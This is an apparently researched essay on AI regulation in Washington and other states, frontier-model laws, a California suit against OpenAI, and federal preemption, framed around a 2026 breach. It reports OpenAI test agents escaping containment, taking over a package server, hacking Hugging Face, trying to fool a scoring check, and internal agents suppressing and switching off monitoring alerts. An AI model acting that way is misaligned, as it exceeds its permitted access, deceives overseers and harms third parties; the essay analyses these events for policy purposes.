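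Sampling doesn't help with chips that inspectors don't know exist. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The uncertainty is as worrying as the middle estimate, because a treaty would start from a count that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

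Reinforcement learning, the training that the coalition blamed for the summer's incidents, is also harder to detect than ordinary training. Much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers and can be spread over several sites. Companies' own records may not help foreign inspectors much. OpenAI, for example, wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when outsiders began testing its systems in 2026.

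*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely separate verification methods, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and programs for whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several at once. The paper concludes that governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology. The devices would also have to reveal enough to prove compliance without giving a rival the model itself.

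An agreement signed now would have to rely mainly on satellites, chip sales records, spies and informants. These could probably expose a secret project with 100,000 chips but would probably miss one with 1,000. With these methods, a pause at the present frontier looks enforceable for a few years, but a lasting ban on superintelligence does not. Congress could fund the missing verification technology before any deal exists, without Beijing's consent.

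## What Washington and other states can already do

A state can pass and enforce its own laws, though it can't check what a Chinese laboratory is training. Brown said in September that Washington was strengthening its laws. His office had just spent two years running the task force behind much of that work.

### The AI Task Force

The Washington Legislature created the Artificial Intelligence Task Force in 2024. Bob Ferguson, then attorney general and now governor, had proposed it, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. The office lists 19 members. Four are legislators, one from each party in each chamber. The others include a police chief, a union official, a computer scientist, an ACLU program director and representatives of Microsoft and Salesforce, but no one from OpenAI or Anthropic.

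The task force published a preliminary report in December 2024, an interim report in December 2025 and a final report on 1 July 2026. Together they made eleven recommendations, and the Legislature had enacted four of them in whole or in part by the time the work ended, the Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026) said. Christine Brewer, a lobbyist for insurance agents, matched the recommendations to bills in *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report* (2026). These four became law:

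- ESHB 2225 regulates companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. It requires disclosures and safeguards for minors.
- E2SSB 5395 bars health insurers from denying care on the word of an AI system alone.
- 2ESSB 5105 fixes a gap in criminal liability for AI-generated sexual images of children.
- ESSB 6002 makes the police disclose their use of automated license plate readers.

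The last of these is much narrower than what the task force wanted. In its interim report, the task force asked police agencies to disclose all their AI technologies and asked officers to vouch for the accuracy of any report they write with the help of AI, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office.

Four more recommendations reached the Legislature and stalled. The first would have made companies that build or use "high-risk" AI adopt and publish plans for managing its risks (HB 2157 and SB 6284). The second would have made developers disclose what data they train on (HB 1168). The third, a grant program for small businesses, passed the House but died in a Senate committee. Legislators rejected an attempt to add the fourth, guidelines on AI in the workplace, to the same bill. No bill covers the remaining three recommendations: a permanent advisory body on AI, more money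 for science and technology teaching in schools, and formal adoption of federal principles for trustworthy AI.

### Laws about using AI

Washington also passed at least two AI laws that did not come from the task force. A 2025 law makes it a crime to use a forged digital likeness of someone, such as a cloned voice, to defraud, harass or threaten. A 2026 law, HB 1170, covers the disclosure of deepfakes and tools for detecting AI-generated content.

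All six laws govern how AI products affect people, such as a teenager talking to a chatbot or a patient waiting for approval of an operation. None governs how a company trains or tests a frontier model, so OpenAI would not have broken any of them by running its July hacking test in Seattle.

The stalled bills wouldn't have changed that. The task force defined high-risk AI by its effect on health, safety or fundamental rights, and HB 2157 is about discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. A research prototype that nobody outside the company can use doesn't make decisions in those areas. HB 1168 comes closer, and the Washington State AI Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) has a recommendation headed "Improve Transparency in AI Development". But nobody could have learned from a list of training data that the agents had found a way through the package server.

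Representative Clyde Shavers, a task force member, is drafting a bill for 2027 that would protect AI developers from some product liability claims if they document their risk testing and disclose known risks, Brewer writes. The protection would be rebuttable, so an injured person could overcome it with enough evidence. The draft would also give companies relief from some regulations while they try out systems for up to 18 months.

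Brown's description of his state's work is therefore accurate, but that work addresses different dangers from the ones in his letter. Washington has made chatbots safer for children and has done almost nothing about agents that escape from a laboratory. This gap partly supports his request to Congress, but it also raises the awkward question of why he hasn't asked his own legislature for a frontier law, since three of his fellow signers come from states that have one.

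### What Brown could do under the Consumer Protection Act

Without a law written for AI, Brown would have to rely on Washington's Consumer Protection Act of 1961. It bans unfair or deceptive acts in trade or commerce and is broad enough to cover almost any business.

Under the state supreme court's decision in *Hangman Ridge v. Safeco* (1986), a private plaintiff has to prove five things, but the attorney general has to prove only three of them: that the company did something unfair or deceptive, that it did so in trade or commerce, and that the conduct affects the public interest. He doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. An act counts as deceptive if it could mislead a substantial part of the public, even if it misled no one. If he wins, a court can order the company to stop, make it repay customers and fine it up to $7,500 for each violation. He can also demand documents before suing.

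His office has used the act over computer security before. In January 2025, just before becoming governor, Ferguson sued T-Mobile over a 2021 data breach that exposed the personal information of about two million Washington residents. The state accused the company, which is headquartered in Washington, of misleading customers about how well it protected their data.

Brown would have a much weaker case over the Hugging Face breach. The act defines commerce as including anything that directly or indirectly affects the people of the state, so he would need to show some effect on them, and no published account names a victim in Washington. OpenAI is also based in San Francisco, and under the US Constitution a Washington court can usually hear a claim against an out-of-state company only if the claim relates to what the company did in Washington. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions there, but a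 claim about testing an unreleased model in California would have little connection to those sales.

Brown's position would improve if a Washington business turned out to own one of the affected datasets. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Otherwise, Brown's best case would be about advertising. OpenAI sells its products to Washington residents, so if it told them something specific and false about how it tests its models, the deception took place in Washington, wherever the agents went. He would need a statement that specific, because a court couldn't easily check a general claim that the company takes safety seriously.

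### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

California was the first state to regulate frontier models directly, with *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) largely rewrote the RAISE Act in January 2026 to match SB 53. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents got onto the public internet.

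The three laws cover the same companies. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting later rounds of reinforcement learning. A *large* frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Most of the duties apply to this group. Because a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027.

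A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it measures and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models used only within the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how much outsiders were involved in them. Roughly every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

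The company writes the framework itself, so these laws mostly hold it to its own promises. The main differences between them are in timing, auditing and penalties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | The same as New York |
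| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

Illinois's audit rule is the first of its kind in any state, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor. The audit checks whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass every year.

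The penalties are small. They apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's maximum for a single violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. Only the state attorney general can sue to collect them.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the breach?

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same words, so the Hugging Face breach either qualifies under all of them or under none. An incident counts if it fits any one of four descriptions:

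1. Someone copies, changes or gets access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.)
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm. The laws define such a risk as a foreseeable danger that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.
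3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The first and third are easy to rule out because nobody was hurt.

The second depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which specifically includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. The July agents did both. But the danger has to be on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and nothing in the published accounts suggests losses close to that. A lawyer could argue that the risk came true on a smaller scale than feared, but the threshold would then have little effect.

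That leaves deception. The agents tried to fool the scorer, which they took for one of OpenAI's own checks. The exception for evaluations shouldn't apply, because ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception.

The stronger reading of the laws is that the company had to report the breach, because hundreds of agents that hide their cheating and break into another company's servers are good evidence of a greater danger. But the company would have had two decent arguments against that reading. As far as METR could tell, the check that the agents were trying to fool was never switched on, so they had no monitoring to subvert. The laws also don't define how much more catastrophic risk is "materially" more, so a cautious company might report such a breach while an evasive one might not.

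Pho (2026) takes the other view of SB 53 in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reporting that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, would have fit the facts better because it counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, as a reportable incident if that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

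In July, only California's law was in force. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July and the company went public on 21 July, so it could have met even a 72-hour deadline by sending the state the same information it made public. The deadlines matter more for the takeover of the package server, which OpenAI's staff discovered on 5 July. If that takeover had been a reportable incident, the deadline under New York's and Illinois's laws would have been 8 July, the day the agents reached the internet again. California's would have been 20 July, a week after Hugging Face ended the attack.

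Even a prompt report might not have stopped anything. The reports are exempt from public records laws. SB 53 lets officials share them with other parts of government, but it doesn't require them to warn a likely victim, and it doesn't give California officials the power to halt a test.

OpenAI, which opposed California's original bill, has since asked the state for a tougher law. Constantin (2026) reported this in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* on 24 August, two days before the company published its technical report on the breach. Three weeks later, a watchdog group called the Midas Project said that OpenAI may have violated the existing law. According to the group, Forlini (2026) wrote in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and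 hadn't done so. If the group is right, the state could win this case much more easily than one about the breach, because it would only have to compare what OpenAI promised with what it posted.

### Demands and investigations

The states that moved first after the breach used their general consumer laws. The 15 Republican attorneys general who wrote to Sam Altman at the start of August argued that OpenAI may have violated state and federal consumer protection and data privacy statutes, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). (Pennsylvania lists Alaska among the signers where Knowles lists Arkansas.)

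The attorneys general's demand that OpenAI preserve its records has practical force even without a court order. A judge can penalize a company for destroying evidence once it has reason to expect a lawsuit, and a company that has received such a demand can't later claim it didn't know anyone wanted the files. Their demand to stop the hacking tests was weaker because only a court could have enforced it, and they hadn't sued.

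Pennsylvania also wrongly describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI never released the prototype, which matters because consumer protection laws are easiest to apply to something that a company sold to the public.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the state's attorney general filed in June, is an example of an easier case. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. It cites the death of a 16-year-old who had talked with ChatGPT at length. Florida still has to prove that ChatGPT caused the harm, but because Floridians use the product, the state doesn't have to explain why it is involved.

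New York Attorney General Letitia James has appealed to whistleblowers for information. Insiders are especially valuable because a state can't see a problem inside a private test environment, and independent researchers and reporters revealed the wiki episode. California's and Illinois's frontier laws forbid developers to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers or violations, but they protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another role who happens to find a message board full of agents may have to rely on older whistleblower laws. New York's frontier law has no whistleblower section.

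### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November, California's Rob Bonta turned his investigation into a lawsuit, filed in San Francisco Superior Court against the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. He had subpoenaed the company on 30 September, a week after signing the coalition's letter.

The complaint accuses OpenAI of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by ignoring warnings, monitoring its experiments badly and misleading the public about safety. It also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for interference with a right the whole community shares, such as blocking a road or polluting a river.

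OpenAI has its headquarters in Bonta's state, so he doesn't have Brown's difficulty with geography. He still has to prove his claims, and the deception claim looks stronger. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents of lost control but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. If OpenAI had presented the 27 as a full count, that would be a serious misstatement. If it had described only some of the incidents, the state would have the harder task of showing that omitting the rest made OpenAI's other safety claims misleading. The two counts may also be based on different definitions of losing control.

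The nuisance claim is more ambitious. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta argues that OpenAI could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. Most of that harm hasn't happened. California courts can act against a threatened nuisance, and in 2017 a state appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint decades earlier, but that lead was already in people's homes. Bonta has to persuade a judge that a company's testing habits are a present danger to everyone. He calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The warnings of 27 June and 5 July help his case. So does an October disclosure, described by Boone, in which OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring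 alerts and switch monitoring off.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to repay any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the violations, and it seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

The size of that last item depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents is one violation, the total is $400,000. If the court decides that OpenAI misled a million Californians and counts each person as a violation, the total is $5 billion. Courts have accepted very large counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge counted tens of thousands of misleading communications.

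OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for recognizing when agents depart from instructions. The objection that OpenAI is being treated unfairly is unlikely to help much in court, just as a driver can't escape a speeding ticket by showing that other drivers were speeding too. It has some force as a policy argument, but it favors the coalition, because a rule for every laboratory makes more sense than a lawsuit against one if they all have the problem.

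The case is in its earliest stage. California gives a defendant 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's answer wasn't due before mid-December.

### Suing afterwards and setting rules beforehand

A lawsuit starts only after something has gone wrong. If the agents had stayed inside the network in July, nobody would have sued over OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests, even though the decision would have been just as careless. A rule requiring the company to check its network before restarting would have applied either way.

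Lawsuits are also slow. California filed four months after the attack ended, and a trial could easily be two years away. If models keep improving at the pace METR has measured, they will be far more capable by then. A verdict on how OpenAI ran its tests in the summer of 2026 may be of little use in deciding how to run tests in 2028.

The coalition's main reason for wanting more than liability is that some harm can't be undone. According to the Illinois Attorney General's summary, the signers asked Congress to act before AI development leads to "irreversible damage". T-Mobile can pay for credit monitoring after it leaks someone's data, but damages can't restore a ruined power grid in midwinter or undo the extinction that Brown's word "existential" implies.

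This is a good argument for setting rules in advance, but states can write those rules too. New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, wherever the developer has its offices, and Washington could copy that clause. Washington could also go further than existing laws and require developers to watch their agents during hacking tests, report any escape even if it hurts no one, and stop when an alert goes off.

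But Washington would have trouble enforcing such a law against a test that takes place in San Francisco, and it would have to find the specialists to do it. If it merely copied California, it would receive the same reports California already gets. Existing frontier laws set rules beforehand, but mainly about disclosure. In New York and Illinois, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it can legally operate a frontier model. This requirement resembles a license, but the statement lists owners, addresses and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the fees the company owes.

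Bonta's suit could produce stricter requirements. If he wins the orders he wants, a judge in San Francisco could decide how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its models, and could punish the company for contempt if it disobeyed. Those safety rules would be binding without a vote in any legislature, but they wouldn't apply to Anthropic, Google or Meta.

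## Whether federal law should override state AI law, and who should enforce it

A federal statute could cover every large developer, but it could also override the state laws that cover them now. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law. This is called preemption, and it takes three forms.

*Express preemption* occurs when Congress explicitly bars states, by statute, from regulating something. Courts then decide which state laws the ban covers. In 1978 Congress barred states from enforcing laws "relating to" airlines' rates, routes or services. The Supreme Court held in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992) that state attorneys general therefore couldn't use their consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements. A clause that broad in an AI statute might end California's suit against OpenAI, which relies on a similar general law.

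*Conflict preemption* applies even if the federal law has no preemption clause. A state law gives way if nobody can obey both it and the federal law, or if it obstructs what the federal government was trying to achieve. Obstruction is harder to predict. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver sued because her 1987 car had no airbag. Honda could have installed an airbag without breaking any federal rule, but it won by five votes to four because federal regulators had wanted carmakers to choose among several safety devices.

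*Field preemption* occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that courts conclude Congress left no room for the states. State laws on that subject are then invalid, even if they copy federal law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for immigrants who failed to carry federal registration papers, even though federal law already punished the same conduct.

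### A minimum or a maximum

Congress can set a minimum that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and Washington State requires $17.13. Federal slaughterhouse rules set a maximum, so when California added its own rules for pigs too weak to walk, the Supreme Court unanimously struck them down in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012).

Suppose Congress gave AI developers 15 days to report a serious incident to a federal agency. The fate of New York's 72-hour deadline, California's own 15-day deadline and Illinois's audit rule would depend on which approach Congress took:

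| Federal approach | New York's 72 hours | California's 15 days | Illinois's yearly audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days as a minimum standard | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 15 days as a maximum standard for reporting | Falls | Survives if Congress allows identical state rules | Survives |
| Federal control of the whole field of AI safety | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| A ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rule | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | Unenforceable |

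If Congress didn't mention state law, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would probably survive, since a company that met it would also meet the federal 15-day deadline. But a developer could cite *Geier* and argue that Congress chose 15 days to give companies time to investigate before reporting. A general clause preserving state law might not defeat that argument, because the statute in *Geier* had such a clause and Honda still won. The coalition therefore needs Congress to write that a stricter state rule doesn't count as a conflict with federal law.

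### Brown's campaign against a ten-year ban

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a provision to the annual budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The provision included no federal rules to replace those laws. Brown and 39 other attorneys general objected. According to the Washington Attorney General's Office, Brown argued that a federal government "taking a back seat on AI" shouldn't stop states from protecting people.

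The House passed the bill anyway. In June, Brown and Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti held a virtual press conference with two senators who opposed the ban, Washington Democrat Maria Cantwell and Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn. Skrmetti warned that the ban would leave people "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech". The Senate Commerce Committee's *State Attorneys General Tell Congress* notes that states could still have passed AI laws under the ban, but would have had little reason to, since they couldn't have enforced them. The Senate's version also made broadband money depend on compliance.

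The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). The vote is poor evidence that 99 senators objected to preemption. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise he had negotiated with Blackburn failed.

That November, Trump asked Congress to block state AI laws, either in the annual defense bill or in a separate one. Insurance Journal reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had called for national standards in place of 50 sets of state rules. Brown joined 35 other attorneys general in a letter against the proposal. The National Association of Attorneys General said the state laws they were defending included bans on sexual deepfakes, limits on setting rents by algorithm, and rules that make companies disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. Congress passed the defense bill without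 the provision.

### Trump's executive order and its results

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that attacked state AI laws by other means. A president can't cancel a state law by signing an order. As an analysis on Mondaq explains, preemption requires a statute, or a binding rule that an agency issues under powers Congress has clearly given it. Trump therefore assigned tasks to federal agencies:

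- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and make the states on the list ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, would explain when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
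- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers would draft a preemption bill for Congress. It would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centers and the state's own use of AI.

The disclosure standard is the biggest threat to the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require disclosure. But the communications commission didn't have to start work on the standard until 90 days after Commerce published its list, and by late April Commerce hadn't published one. The FTC's statement and the broadband conditions were also overdue, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). The advisers' four-page recommendation to Congress had come out in March.

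Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that about $21 billion in broadband money was at stake. Around September, federal officials still hadn't decided how states could spend it, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*.

The order had more effect in Colorado. In 2024, the state had passed a law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning biased decisions by AI in areas such as hiring and mortgage lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the suit. Squire Patton Boggs (2026) called this the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law under the order. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, partly because it exempted discrimination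 meant to increase diversity.

No court decided whether that was right. On the day the Justice Department stepped in, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI in asking the judge to pause enforcement because legislators were already working on changes, as Proskauer reported. Colorado then repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one about transparency. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. But Weiser had been asking for revisions since 2025, so the administration was not solely responsible.

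The FTC proposed its statement that summer, arguing that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". By the time the proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July, Colorado had repealed its law. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the commission can't preempt state AI laws that Congress hasn't displaced. The objection looks sound, because the federal ban on deceptive practices has existed alongside state consumer protection laws for decades, and Congress never told the commission to override them.

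### What was new in September 2026

In May 2026, in his last letter on preemption before September, Brown joined 43 other attorneys general in opposing the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a House bill. They opposed it because it would have overridden state laws on online harms to minors, including harms from AI chatbots. Washington had just passed such a law. "Because Congress refuses to act, they should get out of the way of states," Brown said, according to the Washington Attorney General's Office.

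In all these disputes he defended state law on the ground that Congress was doing nothing. In September he and the coalition asked Congress to do something, and to leave state law in place as well. (The change wasn't total. The May letter also asked Congress to make online platforms design their products with children's safety in mind.)

This weakens Brown's earlier argument. If Congress passes a strong AI law, the federal government is no longer leaving AI regulation to the states, and he needs another reason to keep the states' rules. The Minnesota Attorney General says only that a federal law should maintain "states' ability to oversee the industry", without explaining why.

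The new request also had less support, with 26 signers against 40, 36 and 44 for the letters against preemption.

### The case for one national rule

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Attorneys general in Washington and Idaho object to latest attempt*. A company that sells nationwide has to find out which of them passed, whether they apply to it, and what they require. This is hardest for small companies. Companies also waste money when laws keep changing, as in Colorado, where businesses spent two years preparing for a law that never took effect.

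State laws can also impose contradictory duties. One state might require developers to publish the full results of hacking tests, while another bans publication because criminals could use the results. A developer subject to both laws would have to break one. Even compatible duties can slow the response to a break-in if, in the first days, the engineers who understand it have to explain it to several state agencies on different forms when they should be shutting the agents out.

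The best argument for a national rule is that developers train a model once and sell it everywhere. A developer can't realistically train a cautious version for New York and a faster one for Texas, so a strict rule in one big state becomes the rule for the country. Texans have no vote in New York's legislature, and Congress is the only legislature that represents people from every state.

Trump's order and xAI's lawsuit both include the constitutional argument that states may not unduly burden trade with other states. That argument is weaker in court than in politics. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

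The coalition's own warnings about national security strengthen the case for a national rule, since states can't make a deal with China and most state officials can't see classified test results. If the danger is as serious as the coalition says, it is odd to let each state set its own policy.

Some supporters of preemption want it to be temporary. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asks Congress to displace certain state laws for a limited period while it develops a lasting framework. But if preemption starts before the framework exists, nothing would replace the displaced laws in the meantime, and Congress would be under less pressure to finish.

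### What the states can answer

The argument about cost is strong for laws on hiring or lending, which can affect thousands of small businesses, but weak for the three frontier laws, which mostly bind very large developers and closely resemble one another. A company could meet all three reporting deadlines by reporting to each state within New York's 72 hours. Congress could reduce the paperwork further by requiring the states to accept one federal form.

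The contradictory duties are mostly hypothetical so far. If two states did impose them, Congress could override those two rules without touching the rest.

New York's AI rules can affect Texans, who have no vote on them. But New Yorkers also have no say in how a San Francisco laboratory tests its AI agents, which can reach servers in New York. A weak federal law that barred states from setting stricter rules would leave New Yorkers exposed to the risk from those agents and take away their means of reducing it.

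States can also correct mistakes sooner. If California's frontier law turns out not to cover the Hugging Face breach, the legislature can amend it next session. States couldn't fill the same gap in a federal law that barred them from setting stricter rules; they would have to wait for Congress to act.

These are good reasons to reject a broad ban on state laws, but they don't justify a rule against all preemption. Suppose Congress created a licensing agency that tested a model and approved it. Without preemption, Illinois could still forbid the model's sale. In 2014, Massachusetts banned an opioid painkiller that the federal government had approved, and a federal judge blocked the ban. A licensing system would be much less useful if each state could reverse its decisions.

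Federal law on car pollution offers a possible compromise. Since the 1970s, California has been able to set stricter standards than the federal government's if it gets a federal waiver. Other states may copy California's standards but may not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. An AI law could similarly allow a federal standard and one stricter state standard. But the arrangement depends on continued federal approval. In 2025 Congress and Trump revoked three of California's waivers, and California sued.

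### The bargain Weiser offered

Weiser helped lead the May 2025 letter against the ten-year ban. That November he sent congressional leaders his own letter, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, in which he conceded much of the case for a national rule. He wrote that state laws risked creating a "patchwork quilt of obligations" and used his own state's law as an example of unnecessary cost. He argued that the best federal framework would "in most areas, preempt state authority" and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Until such a framework existed, he opposed broad preemption.

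Ten months later, Weiser signed a letter whose conditions, as the Illinois Attorney General lists them, include a "prohibition on preemption of state laws". Both letters include a request for state enforcement, but their positions on preemption conflict. In 2025 Weiser would have given up most state rules in return for strong federal ones, while the coalition wanted strong federal rules without giving up state ones.

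His signature doesn't prove that he had changed his mind, because 26 officials rarely agree on every line of a joint letter. The Justice Department had also gone to court against his state's law in the meantime, which gave him new reasons for caution. In 2019 he had named the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, as a model for state enforcement. That act generally lets states protect consumers more strongly than federal law does, so it is closer to the letter he signed in 2026 than to the one he wrote in 2025.

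His earlier offer is probably closer to what Congress could pass. Bipartisan House negotiators proposed three years of preemption in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The coalition's refusal to accept any preemption makes more sense as an opening position than a final one.

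### State officials as enforcers of federal law

Even if Congress replaced every state AI rule, it could still let the states enforce the federal ones. It did this in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, or COPPA, which requires websites aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information. The FTC writes the detailed rules. Enforcement by a state then works as follows:

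1. An attorney general who believes that a violation has harmed or threatened the state's residents can sue in federal court on their behalf.
2. The state normally has to notify the FTC first and send it a copy of the complaint. The commission can then join the case.
3. If the state wins, the court can order the company to stop and to pay damages or other compensation.
4. If the FTC has already sued over the same violation, the state can't bring its own COPPA case against that company until the federal one is over.

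COPPA also overrides state laws that are inconsistent with it. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), a federal appeals court allowed state claims that matched the federal rules.

An AI law on this model would make it easier for Brown to sue OpenAI over a test in California. It would let him sue over a *threat* to Washington's residents, in a federal court in California if necessary.

It would also provide more enforcers. A president who dislikes a law can tell his agencies to neglect it, but he can't order Brown to do so. State and federal officials can also work on a case together. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle COPPA claims, with $34 million going to New York and the rest to the FTC.

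The disadvantage of relying on states to enforce a federal law is that enforcement would be uneven. Congress can authorize states to enforce federal law, but under *Printz v. United States* (1997) it can't order them to. Some attorneys general would sue often and others never, depending on their budgets, politics and ambitions for higher office. They could also interpret the law differently. If it required "reasonable" isolation of test environments, California might require a company to cut every internet connection while Florida accepted a filter, so the company would face different requirements under the same federal law.

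Settlements can add rules that no legislature approved. Thirty-three states sued Meta in 2023 under COPPA and their own consumer laws over harm to children. By August 2026, Meta had settled with 52 state and local attorneys general for up to about $16.7 billion and promised to change its platforms. Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt objected that no government could have ordered those changes without violating the First Amendment. This objection is weaker for AI safety, because requiring a company to isolate a hacking test doesn't restrict what anyone may publish. But it is still a problem if a few state lawyers and one company privately negotiate standards that its rivals then have to follow.

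Congress could limit these problems by giving one federal agency the power to issue binding interpretations, sending related cases to a single court, and capping the total penalty for any one incident. It would need to be more careful with COPPA's rule that a federal case blocks a state one, because an agency friendly to the industry could file a weak suit and keep the states out for years. The coalition's phrase "full authority" may mean that it wants no such block. A reasonable compromise would be to let states go ahead if the federal case hadn't reached a judgment or a court-approved settlement within, say, a year.

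## What Congress had before it and what it has done

When the letter arrived, a bill that would let state attorneys general enforce federal AI rules had been before the House for two months, and members of both parties were already questioning OpenAI. Brown said lawmakers "must act to protect the public's interest", KIRO 7 reported.

### Letters and inquiries

On 10 August, House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Speaker Mike Johnson to have the heads of AI companies testify under oath about the summer's break-ins. They had to ask because the minority party can't compel anyone to testify. They also wrote to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asking for answers by 24 August, according to NewsRadio 1000 KTOK's *House Democrats Urge AI CEOs To Testify On Hacks* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter.

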